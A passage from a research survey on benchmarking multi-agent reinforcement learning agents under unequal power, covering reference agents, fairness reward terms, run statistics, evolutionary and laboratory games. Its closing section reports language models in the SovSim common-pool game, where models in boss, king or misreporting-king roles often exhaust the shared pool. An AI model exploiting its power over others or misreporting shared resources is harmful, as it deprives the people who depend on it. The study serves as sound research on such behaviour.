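The eventual winner's rank in the previous round depended on how the results were counted. It came fourth by Elo, a rating based on results against each opponent, and joint second by Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents an agent beats. It was eighth by Ranked Pairs, which gives priority to the most decisive head-to-head results, and thirteenth by a method that treats every run as a separate vote. The agent that led the previous round by Elo came last of six in the final, below the baseline. The finalists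 played with one another, so the change of partners may have affected the rankings as much as the counting method did.

### Reference agents

A score is hard to interpret without known agents for comparison. A suite should include at least four kinds of known agent, and an optimal policy where it is possible to calculate one.

Comparison with a random agent shows whether the other agents have learned anything, but the random agent's score shouldn't be the zero point. In the example game, it cooperates half the time, so its substitution score is 0.5, halfway between the scores of a selfish agent and a fully cooperative one. In one Melting Pot cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

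A selfish agent learns only from its own reward, with the same partners as the tested agents. Melting Pot trains such agents, called exploiters, directly on the test scenarios and uses their results to estimate the highest possible score. In more than a dozen scenarios, the exploiter did no better than a random agent. Some partners were too strong for it, and in games such as Clean Up, selfish learning itself keeps returns low. A selfish agent is therefore a poor upper limit on performance, but it is a useful reference for lack of regard for others if it has learned the game.

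The common-reward agent learns from the total for the whole group, and so represents full regard for others. The fairness-trained agent loses reward when returns are unequal. Demir and colleagues describe two ways to train one. Inequity aversion replaces agent i's reward r_i with

r_i − α/(n − 1) × (sum of max(e_j − e_i, 0)) − β/(n − 1) × (sum of max(e_i − e_j, 0))

where e is a running total in which older rewards fade, and the sums cover the other n − 1 agents. The α term penalises having less than others and the β term penalises having more. Social value orientation instead uses

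r_i − v × |target angle − arctan(average e of the others / e_i)|

where v sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 45° rewards the agent for keeping its own total equal to the average of the others.

A fairness-trained agent can exploit a weaker partner. Suppose an agent with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5 has the strong seat in the example game and faces a cooperator. If we use single payoffs instead of running totals, cooperating is worth 3 − 1.8k to the agent and defecting is worth 1.5 − 0.5k. It cooperates at k = 0 and k = 1 but defects at k = 2, because cooperating would leave its partner earning much more than it does. In the adjusted version of the game, where mutual cooperation gives both players 3, the same agent cooperates at every k. This agent is a useful reference because it shows how one idea of fairness works in each seat, but other agents shouldn't score lower for behaving differently.

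In the example game, always cooperating gives the highest total, so the designer knows the optimal policy for the group. Pant and Yu also calculate reference policies from the formulas in Coopetition-Gym, but one of their learning algorithms exceeded a supposed upper bound in all five collective-action environments, by 0.62% to 1.29%. The reference policy cooperates at a fixed level, whereas the learner varied its level during the episode. In gridworlds, the optimal policy generally can't be found, so the designer has to use the best policy found by any method instead.

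### Retraining under different rewards

An agent's behavior depends on both its learning algorithm and its reward. Pant and Yu separate their effects with a reward ablation, in which they keep an environment's rules fixed and retrain each algorithm under Coopetition-Gym's three reward modes. In private mode, an agent's reward is its own payoff. Integrated mode adds its partners' weighted payoffs, and cooperative mode uses the group's average payoff.

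Pant and Yu compare independent learners with algorithms that train centrally, using information from all the agents, but then act separately. In the environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner finished 8.1% ahead of the best centrally trained one in private mode, but 1.7% behind in integrated mode and 3.5% behind in cooperative mode. (One sentence in the text gives the opposite pattern, but the paper's table and figure agree with these results.) The leading group changed between private and integrated mode in 11 of the 20 environments.

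Some of those changes may be due to chance. The App Store environment belongs to the reciprocity class, where centrally trained algorithms led independent learners by 2.9% overall in integrated mode. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 6.8% lead for centrally trained algorithms to a 1.5% lead for independent learners, so Pant and Yu treat the order in that class as unresolved.

The reward mode also affected whether training worked. In an environment with six agents, three algorithms broke down numerically in all 13 runs under both the integrated and the cooperative reward. Under the private reward, they completed 35 of 39 runs without this problem. Pant and Yu mark such failures in their tables and exclude them from the averages. A suite should also report how often each method fails, because an unstable method could otherwise look good because of its few successful runs.

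In a suite about unequal power, the modes could be the selfish, common and fairness-based rewards of the reference agents. Evaluators should then score every policy on each seat's unmodified returns, whatever reward the policy was trained on.

### Runs and intervals

Episodes played by the same trained policy are not independent evidence about its training method. If a researcher trains ten policies and plays 100 episodes with each, the researcher has ten independent results, not 1,000. For this reason, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) separates averaging over episodes from averaging over training runs, and recommends ten independent runs.

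Even ten runs leave room for rare failures. If none of ten trained policies exploits the weak seat, the method could still produce exploitative policies up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With three runs, the limit is 63%. (Both figures assume that the runs are independent and that each policy clearly either exploits or doesn't.)

Papers also define performance differently. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) averages returns over the whole of training, which penalizes slow learners. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on coordination between agents, uses the last 5% of training. A suite that freezes its policies measures only their final behavior, so its results should include how long each policy trained.

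To estimate uncertainty, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends a stratified bootstrap. For each environment, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the overall score. After doing this thousands of times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

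The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Outliers can dominate an ordinary mean, and zeros on nearly half the tasks may not affect a median. But the interquartile mean would be a poor main measure of harm. Suppose the weak player gets 5 in eight training runs and −1 in the other two. The mean is 3.8, but the median and the interquartile mean are both 5, the same as if none of the runs had produced an exploitative policy.

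*SACHI* also reports the optimality gap, the average of max(0, 1 − score). Scores above 1 don't reduce the gap, so excellent results in one game can't make up for harm in another. If −1 counts as a score of 0 and 5 as a score of 1, the gap in this example is 0.2.

Any average can mislead when training has two typical outcomes. In one Coopetition-Gym environment, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93% when Pant and Yu increased the number of runs from seven to ten. Each run's return was either around 3,000 or between 42,000 and 117,000. A statistical test for more than one cluster gave clear results for two of the algorithms but not for a third, although its runs looked similar. A suite should plot every run, because if some runs produce considerate policies and others produce exploitative ones, the average may not describe any of them.

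### A curve instead of an average

A curve of an agent's score against the asymmetry setting can show whether the agent becomes more or less considerate as it gains power, which a single average over all settings can't. The table shows how a report on the example game might look, with all values invented for illustration. The policies were trained at k = 0, 1 and 2 and occupy the strong seat, with a weak partner that always cooperates. The scores are substitution scores averaged over ten training runs, with 95% intervals in brackets for the two methods under comparison.

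| Agent in the strong seat | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 2.5, held out | Average | Weak partner's return at k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Common-reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Fairness-trained | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.49 | −0.8 |
| Method A | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) | 0.80 (0.54–0.98) | 0.50 (0.20–0.80) | 0.35 (0.10–0.65) | 0.65 | 1.3 |
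| Method B | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.65 | 3.8 |

Methods A and B have the same average, and a test with equal seats would strongly favour A. But A treats its partner worse as the partner becomes more dependent on it. B's scores rise slowly, roughly as the earlier formula for noisy choices predicts for an agent that gives its partner's payoff a fixed weight of 0.3. A's wide interval at k = 2 could mean that half its policies nearly always cooperate and half almost never do, so a reader would also need the ten separate results.

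A full report would include the same table for the weak seat and for partners that retaliate. It would also plot each seat's raw return, since the same substitution score means a larger benefit to the partner when k is higher.

### How a comparison can mislead

Developers may tune their agents to the test. In the Melting Pot contest, teams had ten days to adjust their agents using scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios in the final. In the example game, a developer who knew that the test used k = 0, 1 and 2 could produce a policy that behaved well only at those values. A held-out test at k = 1.5 would reveal this, and one at k = 2.5 would show whether good behavior extends to greater inequality than the agent has encountered. Both values are below 3, where the dilemma ends.

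Introducing new settings and new partners separately before combining them also helps the designer tell which of the two makes an agent do badly. Hidden tests become less useful as developers learn from repeated results, so the organisers could limit the number of submissions and replace some tests each year. Keeping a fixed core of tests would still allow comparisons over time.

Normalised scores can be misleading when the common-reward policy is not the best attainable. In SocialJax's Clean Up, where partial sharing produced nearly twice the return of a common reward, a group could score above 1 and still be far from the best result. The error is worse when scores are compared across settings, if the reference agents find some settings harder to learn than others. Suppose a tested agent always leaves its partners 400 better off than a selfish agent would, while the common-reward agent's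 benefit falls from 800 with equal seats to 500 with very unequal ones. The tested agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although its effect on its partners hasn't changed. Using the best policy found at each setting as the reference would reduce this error, and publishing the raw returns would let readers detect it.

Averaging an agent's scores over seats can hide harm to the player in the weak seat. If a new version of an agent scores 0.2 higher in the weak seat and 0.2 lower in the strong seat, its average stays the same, but it has become less considerate in the position where it can do more damage. A suite with a single ranking could order methods by their lowest strong-seat score across all settings. Method B would then rank above method A, with 0.55 against 0.35. This rule tends to penalise methods with noisy results, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is usually too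 low. The ranking should therefore include intervals and the full curves.

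## How trained agents behave when seats are unequal

Most of the evidence on how reinforcement learning agents behave in unequal positions comes from Demir and colleagues. They trained selfish agents, and agents with a fairness term added to their reward, on the four unequal variants of Coins and Harvest described earlier. The selfish agents defected, as expected. The fairness terms helped in some variants, but in others they led agents to stop playing or attack whoever was earning more.

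### Two fairness terms and their record among equals

The fairness terms are those of the fairness-trained reference agents described earlier. Inequity aversion subtracts α times the amount by which an agent is behind others and β times the amount by which it is ahead. Social value orientation penalises distance from a target ratio between the others' rewards and the agent's own, expressed as an angle, with 45° asking for equal rewards. Both compare each agent's running total e, in which past rewards fade over time:

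e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Demir and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so a reward loses half its weight in about six steps. The agents therefore compare their recent rewards more than their returns over the whole episode.

Hughes and colleagues brought inequity aversion to sequential dilemmas in 2018 and reported that it improved cooperation where selfishness benefits an agent immediately but harms the group later. McKee and colleagues introduced an approach based on social value orientation in 2020. Demir and colleagues tested both approaches on equal agents, and both did better than selfish learning in Harvest. In Coins, social value orientation did not match inequity aversion, even with the best settings they found.

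*SocialJax* shows how much the target angle affects the group's return. The table gives that return for five of the paper's nine environments and compares it with the return of agents trained only on their own rewards.

| Environment | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Own reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 11.81 | 60.38 | 160.43 | 162.25 | 162.46 | 39 |
| Harvest: Open | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 | 67 |
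| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1,060.25 | 1,410.53 | 0 |
| Coop Mining | 210.26 | 207.96 | 415.99 | 630.32 | 647.61 | 446 |
| Mushrooms | 5.94 | 51.26 | 291.55 | 321.22 | 400.85 | 232 |

At 45°, agents cooperate almost fully in Coins but hardly at all in Clean Up, and in Harvest: Open they do slightly worse than at 0°. A likely reason is that taking a partner's coin immediately makes the pair unequal, so the penalty discourages it. By contrast, when everyone overharvests or nobody cleans, all the agents end up equally poor, which satisfies the 45° target.

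The 0° setting is harsher than ordinary selfishness, although SocialJax labels it individualistic. The penalty grows whenever others earn anything, so the agent has a reason to keep their rewards low. This probably explains why returns in Coins, Coop Mining and Mushrooms are far below those of agents trained only on their own rewards.

The sweep somewhat favours 90°, because the researchers chose the penalty weight at that angle and used the same weight at the other angles. The published settings for Clean Up also list only one random seed, so the figure of 1,410.53 may not be typical. All of these agents had equal abilities and rewards.

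### Why equal rewards are the wrong target

In the example game, a strong player with inequity aversion can prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. At k = 2, mutual cooperation gives the strong player 1 and the weak player 5. The strong player is 4 behind, so it values mutual cooperation at 1 − 4α. Mutual defection gives both players 0 with no inequity penalty, so the strong player prefers it when α is above 1/4.

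| k | Payoffs from mutual cooperation (strong, weak) | The strong player prefers mutual defection if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | no limit |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.5, 5.5 | 0.1 |

The penalty for being ahead also works less well when players are unequal. Between equals, a β above 1/5 stops either player from defecting against a cooperator. At k = 2, the weak player needs a β above 1/3. The strong player also needs a β above 1/3 if α is 0, but above 2/3 if α is 1/4.

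In the adjusted version of the game, however, where mutual cooperation gives both players 3, a β just over 1/7 is enough to restrain the strong player at k = 2. That is less than a player would need against an equal. Both versions give the players the same power over each other, so inequity aversion responds to who earns more, not who has more power, and it restrains a powerful agent when that agent is also the richer one.

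A fairness term can even penalise an exploited agent as if it were the exploiter. In an example with two prisoners, the repeat offender gets five extra years on every sentence. If the repeat offender confesses and the first offender stays silent, the repeat offender serves 5 years and the first offender 3. Inequity aversion then penalises the first offender for serving less time, although the first offender is the one who was exploited.

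Social value orientation can also be ambiguous when rewards are negative. The angle is about −27° if an agent gets 2 and its partner gets −1, but also if the agent gets −2 and its partner gets 1. As Demir and colleagues point out, the same angle can therefore describe either a selfish agent or a very altruistic one.

### What happened in training

Demir and colleagues compared five methods. The baseline was independent Q-learning on each agent's own reward. The other four used inequity aversion, social value orientation (with a target of 45°), and a modified version of each, called Fair&LocalIA and Fair&LocalSVO.

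The researchers trained the agents for 5 million steps, which is 10,000 episodes of Coins or 5,000 of Harvest, and tested them over 10 episodes every 50,000 steps. They ran each method ten times and plotted the averages with 95% confidence intervals. For Coins, they recorded each agent type's return and the share of its collected coins that matched its own colour. For Harvest, they recorded return, sustainability, peace and the number of other agents hit. They published curves but no tables of final values, so the direction of a difference is clearer than its size.

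| Variant | Own reward only | Inequity aversion | Social value orientation | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Agents took coins of both colours, and returns fell to about 0 | Some cooperation, with most difficulty for the high-reward agent | Little improvement | With Fair&LocalIA, both agents took only their own coins; with Fair&LocalSVO, they mostly did |
| Coins, spawn-biased agent | Both defected, and the spawn-biased agent earned less | More cooperation | Less cooperation than with Fair&LocalSVO | Fair&LocalIA reached full cooperation much faster than the original |
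| Harvest, unequal rewards | Agents exhausted the apples, and low-reward agents fired more | Low-reward agents stopped moving | Both types hit others equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time removed | Both types took part, and the gap in peace disappeared |
| Harvest, wide-zap agents | Frequent firing, with more hits by wide-zap agents | Better results overall, but a larger gap between the types | A gap between the types | Similar results for both types, with less firing |

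The running total may explain why the high-reward agent struggles in Coins under inequity aversion. A coin's value keeps counting toward an agent's total as it fades. With the weight Demir and colleagues used (β = 0.1), a calculation from their settings suggests that an agent that stays ahead loses about 85% of a coin's value to later penalties. The high-reward agent earns three times as much per coin, so it is usually ahead and has little reason to collect even its own coins.

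Demir and colleagues attribute the low-reward agents' inactivity in Harvest to the size of the penalty for falling behind. With α set to 3, as it was in this game, a low-reward agent's penalty would be at least 30 times its reward from apples if all ten agents ate apples at the same rate. But eating an apple would still have narrowed the gap and reduced the penalty, so standing still was not a good response. The agents probably failed to learn this because most of the penalty depended on what others earned, which made the effect of their own actions hard to detect.

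The high-reward agents then collected the remaining apples, and sustainability among these agents was high. A score based only on them would have made inequity aversion look successful, even though half the group had stopped playing.

Demir and colleagues conclude that, under social value orientation, low-reward agents deliberately targeted high-reward ones. Removing a high-reward agent for 25 steps stops it from earning, which narrows the reward gap and reduces the penalty. Their evidence is that both types scored the same number of hits, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. This fits targeting, but could also happen if high-reward agents often hit one another. A count of who hit whom would show which explanation is right.

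The wide-zap variant is the most relevant to unequal power, because one type of agent has an ability the other lacks. In this variant, inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability compared with selfish learning, but it also increased the differences between the types, which an average over all ten agents would not show.

### Three changes to the fairness terms

The modified methods make three changes. The first is the rescaling described earlier, which uses each agent's own range. Demir and colleagues specify that it affects only the comparison inside the fairness term, so the agent still receives its ordinary reward in full.

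Rescaling would help in the example game. At k = 2, rescaling by each player's full range of payoffs puts the strong player at 2/3 and the weak player at 6/7 under mutual cooperation. The strong player is still behind by 0.19, but it would now prefer mutual defection only if α were above 5.25 + β. However, the smaller differences weaken the penalty for exploitation. Even with α at 0, the strong player needs a β above 1 to cooperate with a cooperator, compared with 1/3 before.

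The second change multiplies each agent's fairness penalties by a number that depends on its type. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence over the environment should meet a stricter standard. These are the multipliers they used:

| Agent type | Coins, Fair&LocalIA | Coins, Fair&LocalSVO | Harvest, Fair&LocalIA | Harvest, Fair&LocalSVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
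| Low-reward | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| High-reward | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Spawn-biased | 8 | 1.5 | not used | not used |
| Wide-zap | not used | not used | 6 | 1.5 |

The multipliers follow the stated principle in Harvest, where wide-zap agents have a larger multiplier than standard ones, but not in Coins. The spawn-biased agent in Coins can change which coins appear, but its multiplier is smaller than its standard partner's. In the variant with unequal rewards, a low-reward agent lowers its partner's reward by 3 when it takes a coin and a high-reward agent lowers it by only 1, yet the high-reward agent's multiplier is three times as large. These values look more like the result of tuning than a measure of influence.

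For inequity aversion, the multiplier increases both penalties, so a powerful agent loses more reward for being ahead, as intended, but also for being behind. That would be counterproductive in the example game, where the strong player earns less from mutual cooperation. Multiplying only β, the weight on the penalty for being ahead, would avoid this.

The third change limits agents to local information. In the original methods, every agent always knows every other agent's running total, but in the modified ones, an agent gets this information only from agents within its 11-by-11 view. For an agent it can't see, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. Demir and colleagues found that the average age of these estimates quickly fell to a low level in Harvest, especially with Fair&LocalSVO.

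This removes the need for a central source of information, but agents still have to report their totals truthfully. A team that trains all the agents can easily arrange this, but truthful reporting would be a strong assumption if several developers supplied them, because an agent that was ahead could gain by reporting a lower total.

Demir and colleagues did not add or remove the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In Coins, each agent can see the whole grid, so local information makes no difference and the improvement must come from the rescaling, the multipliers or both. In Harvest, any of the three could be responsible.

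The missing comparisons also affect the claim that local information works as well as global information. The local methods did at least as well as the original global ones, but they also used rescaled totals and larger weights. To test the claim, the researchers would need to use the same rescaling and weights for agents with global information.

### How far the results support the method

The comparison gave the modified methods an advantage in tuning. Demir and colleagues searched for the original methods' best weights and checked them on equal agents. They reused these weights in the unequal variants, but chose the new multipliers to suit the environment and the degree of asymmetry. Inequity aversion might also have done better with a smaller α for low-reward agents in Harvest. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of tuning attempts on one set of unequal games and compare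 them on another.

Setting the multipliers by hand is also a practical limitation, because a designer has to know in advance which agents have more influence and by how much. Demir and colleagues suggest future work in which agents learn the weights. Their results show that researchers can find weights that work in two environments, each with one kind of unequal reward and one kind of unequal ability, but not that one rule for setting the weights would work at other levels of inequality.

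Demir and colleagues conclude that asymmetry naturally leads different types of agent to behave differently. The two variants with unequal rewards only weakly support this for selfish agents. As argued earlier, rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't change its incentives, so the extra firing by low-reward agents in Harvest must come from the learning process. Halving every agent's rewards and retraining the group would be a useful check. If all ten agents then fired more, the size of the reward would be affecting how they learn.

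This objection doesn't apply to the agents with fairness terms. Those terms compare raw rewards between agents, so rescaling one agent's rewards changes what these agents are trained to do. Their failures in these variants show that the original methods can wrongly treat a difference in units as unfairness. The spawn-biased and wide-zap variants are better evidence about unequal abilities, and the modified methods improved cooperation in both.

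### Training for a fair total

Another approach is to train all the agents on one shared objective that values fairness. Xu and colleagues use α-fair welfare, which gives more weight to gains for agents with low returns. (This α is unrelated to the one in inequity aversion.) At each update, they estimate how much better or worse an action is for each agent than that agent's usual result, and then add up these advantages:

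fair advantage = sum over agents j of (advantage for j) / (ν + expected return of j)^α

The agents update one at a time in a random order, and each accounts for the updates before it. Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the shared objective never falls from one round of updates to the next, and the joint policies approach Nash equilibria of that objective.

They tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in SocialJax's versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Higher values generally gave more equal returns. In Commons Harvest, agents trained with the new methods collected slightly more apples than agents trained with similar methods on the plain total. The gain in Clean Up was minimal, and an earlier method based on proportional fairness (α = 1) seemed to do better. The shaded bands in the graphs show variation within a moving window of training, so we can't tell from them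 whether these small differences would hold across independent runs.

Performance often fell when α was above 1. Xu and colleagues explain that agents with high returns then get almost no weight, so training depends heavily on the agents that are learning worst. Unequal seats could make this worse, because an agent with a narrow view or few abilities may have a low return no matter how the others behave. Its erratic progress would then dominate everyone's training.

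The choice of α would also affect how a powerful agent treats its partner. By the earlier calculation for the example game with ν at 0, the strong player should always cooperate at the two lower values of α that Xu and colleagues tested, but only 82% of the time at 1.5. A suite that used such an agent as a reference would therefore have to state α and should not treat every defection as a failure of training.

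The method also requires positive rewards, which rules out Coins and the example game unless the designer adds a constant to every reward. Adding a constant can change which outcome counts as fairest. The proofs assume that every agent can see the full state. Xu and colleagues have not tested the method in games where agents have different rewards or abilities.

### Incentives that adapt to changing rewards

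In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the size of the rewards changes during training but the dilemma remains. In their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation with either the original payoffs or the rescaled ones. They say it needs precise tuning, so some of its failures in unequal games may come mostly from poor tuning rather than from inequality.

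Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents exchange reward differences and use them to adjust their own rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. Suppose a defector gets T from a cooperator whose recent average is S. Adding the difference, S − T, to the defector's reward and subtracting it from the cooperator's swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with S and the cooperator with T, so defecting is no longer advantageous.

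DRIVE's exchange doesn't depend on the units of reward if all agents use the same units. Altmann and colleagues prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma and report that DRIVE also maintained cooperation in sequential dilemmas as rewards changed.

Between equal cooperators, the differences are zero, so neither player transfers any reward. In the example game at k = 2, where the players are unequal, DRIVE would transfer reward from the weak player to the strong one even though neither had defected. Mutual cooperation gives the strong player 1 and the weak player 5. Suppose each player's average equals its current reward. If only the weak player announces its reward, the strong player ends up with 5 and the weak player with 1. If both announce their rewards, the strong player ends up with 9 and the weak player with −3, which is worse for the weak player than mutual defection. Altmann and colleagues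 don't test this case, because their analysis applies each change in rewards to all the agents alike.

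## Evidence from evolutionary models, people and language models

Few reinforcement learning experiments have tested unequal power, but biologists, economists and psychologists have studied it in simpler games, and researchers have recently put language models in similar positions. Designers can use these results to check a suite. If selfish learners in it don't behave as theory predicts for selfish players, the designer should be able to explain why.

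### Selfish players in evolutionary models

Colnaghi and colleagues model populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread and no player cares about anyone else's payoff. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c. The partner gains (1 + α)b if the cooperator is strong and (1 − α)b if the cooperator is weak, so two cooperators always produce 2b between them. The example game is the case where b = 4, c = 1 and α = k/4.

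Each player either always defects or plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. If players never change their level of power, mutual cooperation is stable when the chance of another round, δ, satisfies

δ > c / ((1 − α)b)

In the example game this is 1/(4 − k), the same as the strong player's threshold from earlier. It rises with k because the weak player then has less to withhold. Mutual defection is stable at every α.

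A suite can test this by training selfish agents in the strong seat with partners that play tit for tat. If δ is 0.4, the agents should cooperate when k is below 1.5 and defect when it is above. If they defect at k = 1, they have probably not learned the game. Cooperation at k = 2 would need an explanation other than self-interest.

Colnaghi and colleagues also let power change from one encounter to the next, so a player can treat equals, stronger partners and weaker partners differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such strategies almost never spread in a finite population, and players end up reciprocating with everyone or with no one.

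The snowdrift game, a form of Chicken, gives a different result. Two people need to clear a road, which takes one person 2c of effort alone or each person c if they share the work. Once the road is clear, the strong player gains (1 − α)b and the weak player gains (1 + α)b. When repeated encounters are fairly unlikely, the most successful strategy reciprocates with equals and stronger partners but defects against weaker ones, so the weaker player does all the work.

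In the example game, no fixed regard for others could explain this pattern of behavior, and it would look like an abuse of power. In the snowdrift game, it may not be one. With values that Colnaghi and colleagues use (b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5), sharing the work gives the strong player 0.1 and the weak player 1.1. If the weak player does all the work, the strong player gets 0.5 and the weak player 0.7, so the total is the same but the payoffs are closer together. The strong player would still get a substitution score of 0 for defecting.

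The dilemma check would catch this problem. When one player defects against a cooperator, effort only shifts from one player to the other, so 2R always equals T + S and the game fails one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions. To include a snowdrift game, a designer would have to make the work take less total effort when the players share it than when one does it alone.

In simulations of both games, average cooperation fell as α rose. Colnaghi and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people also cooperate less in asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the players with the least to gain from cooperation are the most tempted to defect. In their model, the strong players have the least to gain, but they also earn less than their partners when both cooperate. The human results could therefore reflect a dislike of earning less rather than a response to power. Running the example game with and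 without its adjusted payoffs would separate these two explanations for trained agents.

### When inequality helps

Inequality can also support cooperation. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied a repeated game in which each player i receives an endowment e_i every round and contributes a share x_i of it to a common fund. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity r_i and divides the fund equally among the n players:

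payoff of i = (r₁e₁x₁ + … + r_n e_n x_n)/n + (1 − x_i)e_i

Each r_i is between 1 and n, so a contribution raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own payoff for that round. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation can last only if every player with an endowment satisfies

δ × (sum of r_j e_j over the other players)/n ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i

The left side is what player i would lose in the future if the others stopped contributing. The right side is what the player saves by contributing nothing now.

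They then tested the theory on pairs of people recruited online, who played at least 20 rounds. Between 39 and 42 pairs completed each of five treatments. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the formulas above. In each pair of numbers, player 1's comes first.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivity | Most each can give the other | Cost of giving it | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
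|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 40, 40 | 10, 10 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 60, 20 | 15, 5 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 47.5, 32.5 | 2.5, 17.5 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 71.3, 16.3 | 3.8, 8.8 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 23.8, 48.8 | 1.3, 26.3 | none |

Aligned inequality, where the more productive player also has the larger endowment, produced the largest surplus of the five treatments, while cooperation broke down under misaligned inequality. Players also seemed to follow different norms in these two treatments. Under aligned inequality, most of the richer players gave the same share of their endowment as their partner, even though this meant giving three times as much. Under misaligned inequality, they often matched only the amount, giving 25 of their 75.

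The gap in power is wider in the aligned treatment, where one player can give over four times as much as the other, than in the misaligned one, where the ratio is about two. So the size of the gap doesn't predict whether cooperation survives. That depends on how much each player sacrifices by cooperating, compared with what its partner can withhold. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, both players sacrifice the same amount, so a wider gap always makes matters worse for the strong player. In the aligned treatment, the strong player sacrifices little to help, which more than makes up for its partner's weakness.

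A suite should therefore have separate settings for how much a seat can affect others and how much payoff it gives up to do so. Varying only k would reproduce the finding of Colnaghi and colleagues and could falsely suggest that unequal power always undermines cooperation. However, Hauser and colleagues prove that cooperation always fails if one player holds nearly all the endowment, because the others then have too little to withhold.

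The thresholds in the table assume partners that never contribute again after a defection. In the simulations, such partners couldn't sustain cooperation when players sometimes made mistakes, because a single mistake ended it permanently. The successful strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, which contributes if everyone gave the same share in the previous round. Trained agents make mistakes too, so the retaliating partners in a suite need some way to resume cooperation.

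### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied a more drastic form of power, in which one person decides last and can take what the others have left. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes the design in detail. The experiment had 280 participants in groups of four, and each group played a single round. In the common-pool version, the group starts with $120, and each person can take up to $30 in steps of $3. The payoff is

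(amount taken)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

Someone who takes $3 therefore gains $1 directly and loses 75 cents from the shared part, while each of the other three also loses 75 cents. The taker is 25 cents better off and the group is $2 worse off. In the boss version, one person sees what the others took before choosing, but still has the same $30 limit. The king also chooses last but can take everything that remains.

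Cox and colleagues paired each of these games with a public-good version, in which everyone starts with $30 and decides how much to contribute. The incentives are the same, but kings took an average of $18.16 in the common-pool game and only $0.63 in the public-good game. Whether people were taking from a shared pool or from one another's contributions apparently made a large difference. Selfish agents trained from scratch shouldn't reproduce this difference, because they respond only to rewards. Language models might, so designers who test them should include both versions.

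The averages are hard to interpret. The $0.63 for kings in the public-good game is probably what they took from other people's contributions, because if it were all they kept, they would have given away almost all of their own $30. If the $18.16 is on the same scale, it comes on top of a $30 share, and kings in the common-pool game took about $48. The other players seem to have left them about $70 on average. On either reading, human kings left some money behind, although a selfish person playing a single round would take it all.

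### Language models in the same positions

SovSim, the simulation that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduced in May 2026, turns the common-pool game into one of up to 12 rounds for language models. The pool again starts at $120. Whatever remains after a round doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Four agents play under one of four sets of rules:

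- Equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing the others' choices, with the same limit.
- A king chooses last and can take everything that remains.
- A misreporting king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and they see only this announcement.

All four agents in a game use the same model. The prompts explain the rules and the payoff formula but don't encourage restraint or greed. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five per entry, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The first six models are those in the paper's main results.

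| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
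| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For the six main models, survival fell by an average of 53.3% with a boss, 76.7% with a king and 86.7% with a misreporting king, compared with equals. For the other five models, it fell by an average of only 12% with a boss.

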